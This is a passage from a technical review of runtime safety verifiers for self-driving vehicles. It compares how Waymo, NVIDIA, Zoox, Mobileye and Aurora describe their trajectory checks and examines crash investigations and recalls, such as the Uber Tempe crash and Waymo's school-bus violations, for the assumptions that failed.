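| No brake command in these cases | 75 (0.05%) | 8,387 (24.2%) |
| Encounters without a collision | 18 | 71,497 |
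| Needless brake commands in these cases | 4 | 799 (1.1%) |

The system is therefore much better at following another car than at protecting pedestrians. It issued a brake command in the remaining 75.8% of crossings, but did not necessarily avoid a collision. On average, the command came 0.35 s before impact and only 0.05 s before the last moment for effective braking, while the simulated brakes take 0.2 s to start responding.

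Pan and colleagues accept the missed crossings to keep false alarms low. At a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, a car that meets 100 harmless crossings of this kind in a day would make about one needless emergency stop. They expect the main system to handle any pedestrian who stays visible for several scans and reserve the second scanner for sudden intrusions. This works if the main system is only slow, but if its detector never picks up the pedestrian, the second scanner is the only protection left, and it is tuned to leave such cases to the main system. As calculated earlier, a check that fails in a quarter of dangerous misses reduces their number only fourfold.

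### Watching the detector for signs of a miss

Some monitors look for warning signs inside the detector instead of relying on a second detector. *TRIM* summarises activity in the inner layers of a network that processes laser scans, and tracks these summaries over time to predict whether the network is missing an object or soon will. The detector needs no retraining, so developers could add such a monitor to an existing car.

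This monitor depends on the detector it supervises, so if a cyclist leaves no trace in the scan, the network's activity may look normal too. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence by adding knowledge from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. It predicts directly whether the detector has missed a person, including when the detector's own signals look normal.

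A yes-or-no warning does not include a position, so the verifier cannot compute an occupancy from it. The planner could slow down or increase its distances, but it could not check whether a particular trajectory avoids the undetected person. However, the verifier can use an obstacle reported by a second detector directly in the overlap test.

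## What companies disclose about verifiers in their vehicles

The robotaxi operators Waymo and Zoox, the lorry automation company Aurora, and NVIDIA and Mobileye, which supply driving systems to car makers, all describe some check on the planner while the vehicle is driving. Almost everything known about these checks comes from the companies themselves, mostly from blog posts and product pages. They outline their designs but publish almost no measurements of how well the checks work.

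### A check on a learned planner

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a large model that combines camera, laser-scanner and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. A smaller model, trained to imitate the large one, runs in the car. Waymo says "a separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" then verifies the trajectories.

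Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, adds that the layer is itself "AI-based" and checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory violates a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo mentions reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, among the layer's techniques but does not say which parts of the check are learned. A program can test a braking limit with simple arithmetic, but collision risk depends on what other drivers will do. If a learned model predicts that, its error rate has to be measured because no proof covers its predictions.

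Waymo calls the layer independent but does not say whether it has its own perception. According to the December post, the driving model outputs objects and road layout in a structured form that allows safety validation during driving. The part of the model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The layer therefore seems to rely at least partly on the model it checks, so if the model misses a cyclist, the check could miss the cyclist too. Waymo also does not disclose whether, after the layer rejects a trajectory, the car requests another, follows a stored one or stops.

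NVIDIA runs two complete driving systems side by side in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end model and a "parallel classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA says elsewhere that the classical stack adds "safety guardrails". A policy and safety evaluator chooses between the two systems. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists this evaluator among the system's components.

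The most specific account of how the evaluator chooses comes from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as reported by TechInformed. He said that when confidence in a situation is low, the evaluator goes back to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". Huang did not explain how the system measures confidence or how low it must fall. The measure could be the driving model's own estimate or a second model's judgement that the scene is unfamiliar.

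A confidence test can accept a plan that a safety condition would reject. For example, a plan to pull in 5 m ahead of a fast car fails a distance rule but passes a test of confidence alone if the model assigns it high confidence. NVIDIA has published a suitable rule in Safety Force Field, but neither Kani's post nor the current product page connects it with the evaluator. On the product page, NVIDIA promises "independent safety safeguards" and runtime monitoring but gives no criteria.

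The driver is a further check in the CLA. The head of Mercedes-Benz called the car's software "a very sophisticated level two system", which means a person must supervise it at all times. Kani says NVIDIA's software contributed to the car's top safety rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. That rating covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane-keeping, so it is not evidence of how well the evaluator chooses.

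### Checks with separate perception

Zoox claims more independence for its check. The company's text, reposted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), describes an extra layer that examines the main system's planned trajectory "using its own perception and algorithms" and decides whether to intervene. According to a Zoox job advert, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the collision avoidance system processes raw sensor data with geometric algorithms and deep learning, and looks for obstacles the vehicle is about to hit on its intended path.

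This design could catch a pedestrian the main system missed, which a verifier that shares the main system's environment model cannot do. It resembles the geometric obstacle detector in Perception Simplex, except that Zoox's is partly learned. The advert mentions the vehicle's sensor suite but no separate sensors, so dirt on a scanner might still affect both systems. Zoox does not disclose what distance or braking values trigger an intervention, or whether the vehicle then brakes, swerves or requests a new plan.

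Mobileye describes a design with three systems. The *primary* proposes a trajectory, the *guardian* checks whether it is valid, and the *fallback* has its own trajectory ready. The vehicle follows the primary's trajectory if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's otherwise. The company developed this scheme because a majority vote can settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, but not a choice among three different paths.

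Slides from Mobileye apply the same scheme to perception, with the primary and the fallback each estimating where the lane is. They also claim that if each system fails with probability at most *ε*, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of *ε*². If each system fails with probability exactly *ε*, the combination fails in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it: *ε*².
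- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too: *ε*²(1 − *ε*).
- The primary is right, the guardian wrongly rejects it, and the fallback is wrong: *ε*²(1 − *ε*).

The sum is 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. If each system fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million. But if a shared cause makes the primary and the guardian fail together once in 10,000 cases, the combination fails at least 100 times in a million.

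Mobileye develops its camera subsystem separately from its radar and laser-scanner subsystem to make their failures more independent. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives on cameras alone and one on radar and laser scanners alone. In the company's braking example, however, the guardian (radar) and the fallback (laser scanner) belong to the same subsystem. A fault in something they share could make the guardian reject a correct camera result and the fallback replace it with a wrong one. The scheme also does not check the fallback's output, whereas an arbitration graph verifies every option except the emergency stop.

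Mobileye relies on RSS for decisions about other traffic, so its assumptions are the best documented of the five. But Mobileye's description of its safety method omits the parameter values that its own vehicles use.

### Rules within a learned ranking

Aurora's design is the closest of the five to an arbitration graph. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes software that proposes many possible behaviours, ranks them and follows the best one, many times a second. The software proposes only trajectories that a lorry can physically drive. It applies more complicated requirements during the ranking, whereas an arbitration graph would use a separate verifier.

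Some of these requirements are *invariants*, rules that must hold throughout the drive. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives stopping at red lights as an example. Bagnell adds that the lorry must stay on the roadway and that invariants govern how it reacts to a vehicle driving the wrong way on a motorway. Invariants are most useful in such rare situations because recordings of expert drivers may contain no example, or a bad one.

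Aurora learns the rest of the ranking from expert drivers. The model gives each trajectory a reward *R*, and the probability that an expert would choose that trajectory is proportional to e^*R*. If two proposals differ in reward by 2, an expert is about 7.4 times as likely to choose the better one. A learned reward can therefore make running a red light very unlikely but cannot exclude it, so Aurora adds explicit rules.

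Bagnell points out that a rule against leaving the roadway requires the software to represent the roadway internally. Aurora's invariants therefore depend on its perception, and a lorry that misreads a red light as green can drive through it without its software detecting a violation. Aurora makes these internal readings visible so that engineers can tell whether the software missed the light, misread it or made a bad decision. This helps them correct the fault afterwards, but neither Urmson nor Bagnell describes a second perception system that would catch it in time. They also do not explain what the lorry does if every proposal violates an invariant.

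The table compares the five designs as their developers describe them.

| Developer | What is checked | Learned or rule-based | Own perception | After a rejection | Published assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | every proposed trajectory, against physical limits and traffic laws | AI-based, with hard limits | not disclosed; seems partly shared | not disclosed | none given |
| NVIDIA | confidence in the situation | not disclosed for the evaluator | classical stack has redundant sensing; evaluator not disclosed | classical stack takes over | none given for the evaluator |
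| Zoox | planned trajectory, for collisions | both | yes | the layer intervenes; manoeuvre not disclosed | none given |
| Mobileye | the primary's trajectory or lane estimate | RSS is rule-based; guardian not disclosed | separate sensor subsystems | fallback takes over | RSS formulas, without the values in use |
| Aurora | proposals, during ranking | fixed invariants in a learned ranking | none described | another proposal; no account of what happens if all fail | examples of invariants |

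These descriptions are too general for an outsider to predict whether a company's verifier would accept a given manoeuvre. In the earlier example of a lane change ahead of a faster car, raising the other driver's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² turned a rejection into an acceptance. None of the five companies gives the value it uses in these accounts.

### The case for training safety into the model

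Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, train a single model to do the whole driving task. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, on why the company gave up its modular code. He said the old approach was easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve argues that its model adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Both expect simple designs trained on more data to win in the long run.

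Some of the best support for this view comes from companies that keep explicit rules. Urmson describes a lorry that needs to change lanes before its exit when the only gap would bring it too close to another driver. That driver slows slightly, perhaps to make room. Urmson does not believe any simple set of logical statements can give the right answer here. Waymo also says it prefers to let data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.

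A fixed condition can also make a vehicle stop when a better response is available. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes a design that switches between several driving channels and compares it with an RSS-based check in simulation. The RSS check failed to keep the vehicle available in every test in which an object stayed in front of it, and its interventions required braking at 8 m/s². With three channels, the new design needed such hard braking in only one test, at speeds above 10 m/s. The paper's comparison may favour its own design, but Koschi and Althoff's verifier also sometimes left a planner without a safe trajectory.

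The argument for measuring safety statistically is that proofs depend on assumptions. A proof about following distance holds only if the sensors detect the car ahead and the brakes work as expected. A measured crash rate includes crashes caused by missed cars, wet roads and drivers who break the rules, even if no engineer anticipated them. If a model trained on enough data has fewer serious crashes than one with a proven distance rule, passengers and other road users are better off with the trained model.

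The difficulty is obtaining that measurement before many people have been exposed to the risk. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, call this the *approval trap*. Their framework supported the approval of a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. They illustrate the problem with three sensors and a vehicle that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. The estimated probabilities of a miss are then 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and if failures are independent, the vehicle fails to brake with probability

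(1·2 + 1·3 + 2·3)/1002² ≈ 0.000011,

ignoring a negligible correction. If the developers could test only the complete vehicle, they would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. Knowing the internal structure thus reduces the data required by a factor of 100, provided that the failures really are independent. A single model that takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory offers fewer parts to test in this way.

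Training on human driving can also teach bad habits. Mobileye's example is the rolling stop, which drivers make so often that a model may learn it as correct. Urmson expects developers to patch such faults one by one, until a supposedly end-to-end system is full of hand-written exceptions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). He gave no figures, and Mobileye, Waymo and Urmson's company all sell or operate designs that compete with end-to-end systems. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a head start.

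The two camps are closer than their marketing suggests. Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, which means that training adjusts the whole network to correct errors in the final trajectory. The output of such a model can still be checked, as Waymo's and NVIDIA's designs show. The camps mainly disagree about whether the protection added by an explicit check outweighs the unnecessary stops it causes.

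Wayve's architecture diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and in 2024 the company described an Emergency Reflex, which it trains with simulation and can supply with data from additional sensors. Understanding AI found no details of how the safety subsystem works. Wayve's wording suggests a learned part of the driving model more than an external test that accepts or rejects trajectories. In his remarks, Elluswamy explains why Tesla changed its architecture but does not describe a check on the finished trajectory, so it is unclear from them whether Tesla has one.

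### Why a low crash rate does not validate the verifier

Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This figure reflects the combined effect of the sensors, the maps, the driving model, the validation layer and the choice of roads. Waymo does not say when it added the validation layer, so outsiders cannot compare crash rates before and after the addition.

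Suppose that in fleet A, the planner proposes 100 trajectories per million miles that would end in a crash, and the verifier stops 99 of them. In fleet B, the planner proposes two, and the verifier stops one. Both fleets have one crash per million miles. If fleet B switches to fleet A's planner and its verifier still stops half the dangerous proposals, it will have 50 crashes per million miles. Nobody could have predicted this from the crash rate alone, although protection against an unreliable planner is the main reason for having a verifier.

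A verifier is also harder to test on the road when the planner is good. To show with 95% confidence that a verifier misses fewer than 1% of dangerous proposals, a developer needs about 300 independent ones, all of which the verifier must catch. Fleet A would collect them in 3 million miles, while fleet B would need 150 million. Deliberately damaged trajectories, as in Orzechowski's simulations, provide cases much faster, but they may differ from a real planner's mistakes.

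Zoox's main measure is a predicted number of miles per collision, injury and fatality, which combines the risks from driving software, the vehicle and operations. The company says on CleanTechnica that this measure does not adequately cover rare situations in which a vehicle has to avoid a collision, so it tests these separately in simulation, where the robotaxi must do at least as well as a typical human driver. Zoox has not published a comparison of these tests with the collision check on and off, which would show what the check contributes.

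Zoox has published neither its target nor its current estimate, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). The company told Axios that 3 million miles of driving gave it high confidence in its predictions (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). That may be enough to test a predicted rate of minor collisions, but it is too few miles to test a predicted rate of fatalities, because human drivers cover about 30 million miles per fatal accident on the figures from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Axios also notes that the framework is Zoox's own method, not an independent certification.

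In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Mobileye's chief technology officer and chief executive, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), give another reason not to rely on averages. They argue that human crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so having a lower crash rate than humans is necessary but not sufficient. A vehicle could crash less often than people do and still take risks that no careful driver would take. They want developers to state where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk, which would require developers to publish the verifier's assumptions.

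### Figures that would show what a verifier does

A useful disclosure would start with how often the verifier rejects a trajectory, and why. The number alone can mislead, because a vehicle that decides five times a second may reject ten trajectories during one two-second conflict. The reasons matter because many rejections prevent no crash. Vitelli and colleagues found that excessive steering jerk, a sudden change in steering, was among the main causes of rejection in their simulations. A developer could estimate how many crashes the verifier prevented by simulating what would have happened if the vehicle had followed each rejected trajectory, with the planner able to correct itself in the next cycle.

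Companies need to report false alarms per hour or per mile. At five decisions a second, even a verifier that wrongly rejects only one safe trajectory in 100,000 would raise a false alarm about every five and a half hours. The effect depends on how the vehicle responds. Switching to an equally good trajectory is harmless, while an emergency stop on a motorway may cause a crash.

Missed hazards are the hardest to count because most leave no trace. If the verifier accepts a dangerous trajectory and another driver brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate. A developer would have to review a sample of accepted trajectories with a better detector or human judges who do not rely on the vehicle's own environment model. The developer should also sort misses by cause, because unrelated software faults need different repairs from a shared weakness, such as low sun blinding the planner's and the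 verifier's cameras at once. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists shared causes of failure among the possible flaws in a monitor design, such as dependence on the same satellite positioning or sensors that struggle in the same situations.

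## Crash investigations and recalls in which an assumption failed

Most public information about assumptions that failed on the road comes from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and can examine a vehicle's recorded data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and requires manufacturers to report the defect and the remedy to it when they recall a product, including software.

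According to the published explanations, the failed assumptions were in perception, prediction, planning or the response to a crash, not in a runtime verifier. A verifier would have to make many of the same assumptions, so the cases show where it could fail. Companies tested what other software would have done in the Uber crash in Tempe. For the other cases, this can only be inferred from the published descriptions.

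### Wrong limits on what others will do

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator on board. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB used the recorded data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and what path it had predicted for her.

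| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | vehicle and unknown object in turn | left lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
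| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted each object's path partly from the typical goal of its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so its predictions did not reflect the woman's steady movement towards the car's lane. At 1.5 s before impact it planned to steer round her, but by 1.2 s this was no longer possible.

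Uber's software never classified the woman its car struck as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told the NTSB that they occasionally encountered people crossing this way.

A verifier using worst-case occupancy would probably have prevented the crash. When the software first placed the pedestrian in the left lane, the car was 74 m from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s. With a delay of 0.4 s and braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in 37 m, which takes 3.3 s. A person walking at 2 m/s covers 6.5 m in that time, and the lanes there are only 4.1 m wide. A verifier that assumed she could walk in any direction would therefore have found an overlap with the car's path while the car still had twice the distance it needed to stop.

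A verifier built for legal safety might have ruled out the possibility that the pedestrian would cross, because crossing there was against Arizona law. But she was already in the road when the radar first detected her, so Koschi and Althoff's prediction tool could have detected the violation and widened its prediction in time.

The car also had a separate check, Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, but this shut down whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found on a closed course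 that a standard car of the same model either avoided a crossing dummy or slowed significantly.

Uber changed its software to expect people to cross anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. It also arranged for Volvo's system to stay on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

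In March 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, braked too late for a San Francisco bus that had slowed, and hit the back of it at about 10 mph. According to The Robot Report, Cruise found an error in how its software predicted the movement of articulated vehicles. The software had correctly recognised from the front section that the bus could bend, and it predicted how connected sections would move. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles and replaced it with a newer version. The recall summary, *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023), also mentions tractor-trailers.

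Here the software correctly identified a vehicle but predicted its motion badly. A following-distance rule such as RSS, applied to the measured position of the bus's rear, would probably have made the car brake earlier, whatever the software expected the front section to do. Even if the bus had already stopped, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs only 2 m to stop from 10 mph. A geometric obstacle detector with its own access to the brakes might also have been enough, since it would not have used the prediction.

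Zoox's May 2025 recall also concerned a prediction. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that an unoccupied Zoox vehicle collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April, and that the recall affected 270 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox says that above 40 mph its vehicle could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car emerging from a driveway and then be unable to avoid the car. The risk was greatest with cars that creep forward but eventually stop. The recall covers software from before 17 April 2025.

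A creeping car may continue or stop with its bonnet in the road. A worst-case occupancy covers both possibilities, so a verifier that used it would not have relied on the confident forecast. But the vehicle would have had to slow down before coming within 27 m of a car that might pull out, because that is its stopping distance from 40 mph with the same 0.4 s delay and braking at 8 m/s².

### A wrong picture of the scene

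In Tempe, the software lost information that its sensors had already delivered. Two later recalls involve the same weakness.

In May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions, the officer was then temporarily hidden, and a collision followed. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies, is a weaker source but gives more detail from the recall filing. It says that cross-traffic blocked the view, the junction then looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

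Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report of what may be the same crash, in Austin, Texas. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, and the crash damaged property but injured nobody. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November.

The failed assumption seems to have been that an instruction lapses when the person who gave it disappears from view. A collision check against visible traffic would have passed because the junction looked empty. A rule to stay put until an officer gives a new signal would probably have prevented the crash. Checking for collisions with phantom vehicles behind the obstruction might also have prevented it, unless the verifier excluded them because the Waymo car had priority. That exclusion is particularly dangerous when an officer is directing traffic, because a verifier that works out priority from signs and lights can then be wrong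 about who may go.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox reports that, in rare cases, a vehicle that has stopped or is moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. A separate system alerts Zoox's remote staff when it detects an impact, but it does not look for the person.

Neither an overlap test nor phantom road users would help if the software treats the space beside the vehicle as observed and empty. It would be safer to treat a person's last known position as occupied until the sensors have detected the person leaving. A dedicated short-range sensor could also help, provided it covers the places where the main sensors stop detecting people.

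According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke from an active fire on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid part of the scene, which had no cones around it. The vehicle drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it back out, and firefighters then coned off two of the three lanes. Zoox later developed a software update.

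The vehicle apparently treated the road inside the smoke as usable. If the verifier had treated the edge of the smoke as a wall, as it would the limit of view at a bend, the vehicle would have had to stop outside. A second laser scanner might not have helped, because smoke can block both. But stopping outside would have left an empty vehicle near a fire scene until a human moved it, so the stricter condition needs a fallback that keeps the way clear for fire engines.

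### A missing rule, or one that another rule overrode

US drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how its cars came to break this rule:

1. The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which included school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
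3. After the change, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

In the first known event, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus before the bus's stop arm had retracted. Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 cars to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

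In its filing, Waymo attributes the fault to planning and prediction and does not mention a verifier, although it described its onboard validation layer the same month. The priority feature had not caused this behaviour until the prediction method changed. A separate rule that a stopped car must not move while the stop arm is out would not have depended on the priority feature or the prediction method. It would probably have prevented these violations if the car had detected the arm correctly. A second view of the bus would have added little, since the cars had already recognised that they should stop.

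The remedy may not have been sufficient. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 9 November 2026, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The school district in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. The NTSB also opened an investigation into an incident on 12 January and similar ones in Austin. The later violations may have a different cause, so they do not prove that Waymo's original explanation was wrong.

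Waymo's cars also entered closed stretches of motorway. The Washington Times (2026) reports that cars near Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

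The two causes need different remedies. A fixed ban on closed lanes would stop the software from weighing the closure against another hazard, but it would not work if the car failed to recognise the closure. A separate check of signs and cones could catch some of those failures. The ban would also need exceptions, such as when a police officer directs traffic through a closed lane.

AutoSpies counts eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California then barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo stopped using motorways nationwide while it worked on a remedy. This in effect removed motorways from the operational design domain, a fallback that works even if nobody yet knows how to correct the software.

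A flood exposed a missing condition on the state of the road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit but drove in, and the water swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) lists tighter weather limits and a map update as the interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles.

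Waymo said its software could detect the hazard but did not respond strongly enough. A test for overlap with other road users would have accepted the trajectory because water is not a road user, and so would a drivability test that checked only speed, braking and steering. A rule that treats possibly impassable water as an obstacle would have stopped the car, but it would also cause needless stops on fast roads unless the car could distinguish a flood from a puddle. A second sensor would therefore be most useful if it helped estimate depth.

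A legal check can also find a fault that has not yet caused a crash. Zoox recalled software in December 2025 because its vehicles had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near junctions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). To catch these crossings, a verifier would need a definition of "unnecessarily" that a program can test.

### A fallback presumed safe

In Tempe, Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if it needed braking above 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second so that it could confirm the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

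Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. A verifier normally blocks a doubtful manoeuvre and lets the car brake, but this procedure treated braking as the doubtful manoeuvre. The actual fallback was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about one second before the impact. The software did not alert her when the delay began. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

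The limit on jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, was also a problem. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 19.3 m/s and was a little over 20 m from the woman, with 1.2 s left before impact. At the limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s². A rough calculation gives an impact speed of about 35 mph even without the delay, compared with the actual 39 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, and with that value the impact speed would have been about 25 mph. Braking earlier, in response to a better prediction, would have helped much more.

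Uber's rule, like the duty to evade in RSS, did not require hard braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the software brake to reduce a crash's severity as well as to avoid one. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time.

Cruise's crash of 2 October 2023 shows how a fallback manoeuvre can injure someone after the first impact. According to Autoblog (2023), a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise robotaxi could not stop in time and hit her as well. The robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over.

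Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some crashes to get them out of traffic. It told NHTSA that the system had "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The failed assumption was therefore in the software that classified the crash and chose the response, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) calls the Collision Detection Subsystem. Its classification determined whether the car moved, although it is not a trajectory verifier.

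Cruise stopped its driverless service on 26 October and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA (2023), Cruise updated its supervised test cars and promised to repair the driverless ones before returning them to service.

Staying still would have prevented the dragging, though not the robotaxi's first impact. An overlap test might have accepted the pull-over, because a person lying under or close against a car can be outside the sensors' view and missing from the environment model. A stricter condition would let a car move after hitting something only once it has confirmed that nobody is underneath or in its way. A sensor aimed at the road under the front of the car could confirm this. Without one, the car would have to wait for a human.

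A Waymo car hit a student near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to the NTSB (2026), the student reported minor injuries, and a remote assistant called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. A remote assistant can prevent a car from pulling over automatically, but needs a view of the space around and under it. The published account of the investigation gives no cause for the collision, so the crash cannot yet be assigned to any of the four kinds of failure.

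Standing still or braking can be dangerous too. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a Zoox test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes hit the back of another Zoox test vehicle. Both crashes are in Zoox's chronology, published by NHTSA (2025). Cruise also issued a recall for unexpected braking, acknowledging in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) that a road user following closely could hit the car as a result.

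The proofs by Pek and Althoff do not cover such rear-end collisions. Suppose the ego vehicle and a follower both travel at 20 m/s, and the follower reacts after 1 s and brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle also brakes at 8 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 20 m. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², a gap of 4 m is enough, but the ego vehicle takes 50 m to stop instead of 25 m. A fallback that accounts for the gap behind could brake more gently when the obstacle is far enough away, but it would still have to brake hard for a pedestrian 30 m ahead.

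In the Las Vegas cyclist case, a second sensor might have confirmed that hard braking was unnecessary. But a vehicle that must wait for two sensors to agree may brake too late for a real hazard, a risk Uber took with its one-second delay.

### What recalls and investigations leave out

Investigators and regulators usually learn of a failure because someone was hurt, something was damaged or the vehicle broke a traffic law. If a verifier rejects a dangerous lane change and the car stays in its lane, there is normally no crash to report, so these cases cannot show how often verifiers succeed or which kind of assumption fails most often. The size of a recall does not show this either. Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars because they all ran the same software, but the company knew of only 12 citations.

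The accounts also differ greatly in detail. For Tempe, the NTSB had recorded data, video and interviews, and could compare the software's predictions with the woman's actual path at intervals of a few tenths of a second. In recalls, the manufacturer describes its own defect and may reveal very little. The field for the cause contains only "NR" in both Cruise's report on the pedestrian crash and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), about Waymo cars that had hit gates and chains. An outsider cannot tell whether the Waymo cars failed to detect the barriers, misjudged where they were, or planned a path through them.

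If a crash report or recall notice doesn't mention a verifier, the vehicle may have had none, or it may have had one that accepted the trajectory. In the first case the developer could add a check, but in the second an existing check contains the wrong assumption, and other manoeuvres may depend on that assumption.

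## Standards and safety cases that record and monitor assumptions

Outsiders can question an assumption before it causes a crash only if the developer has written it down. Several standards and a new set of UN rules now push developers to do this, but they do not set most of the numbers.

### What IEEE 2846 asks for

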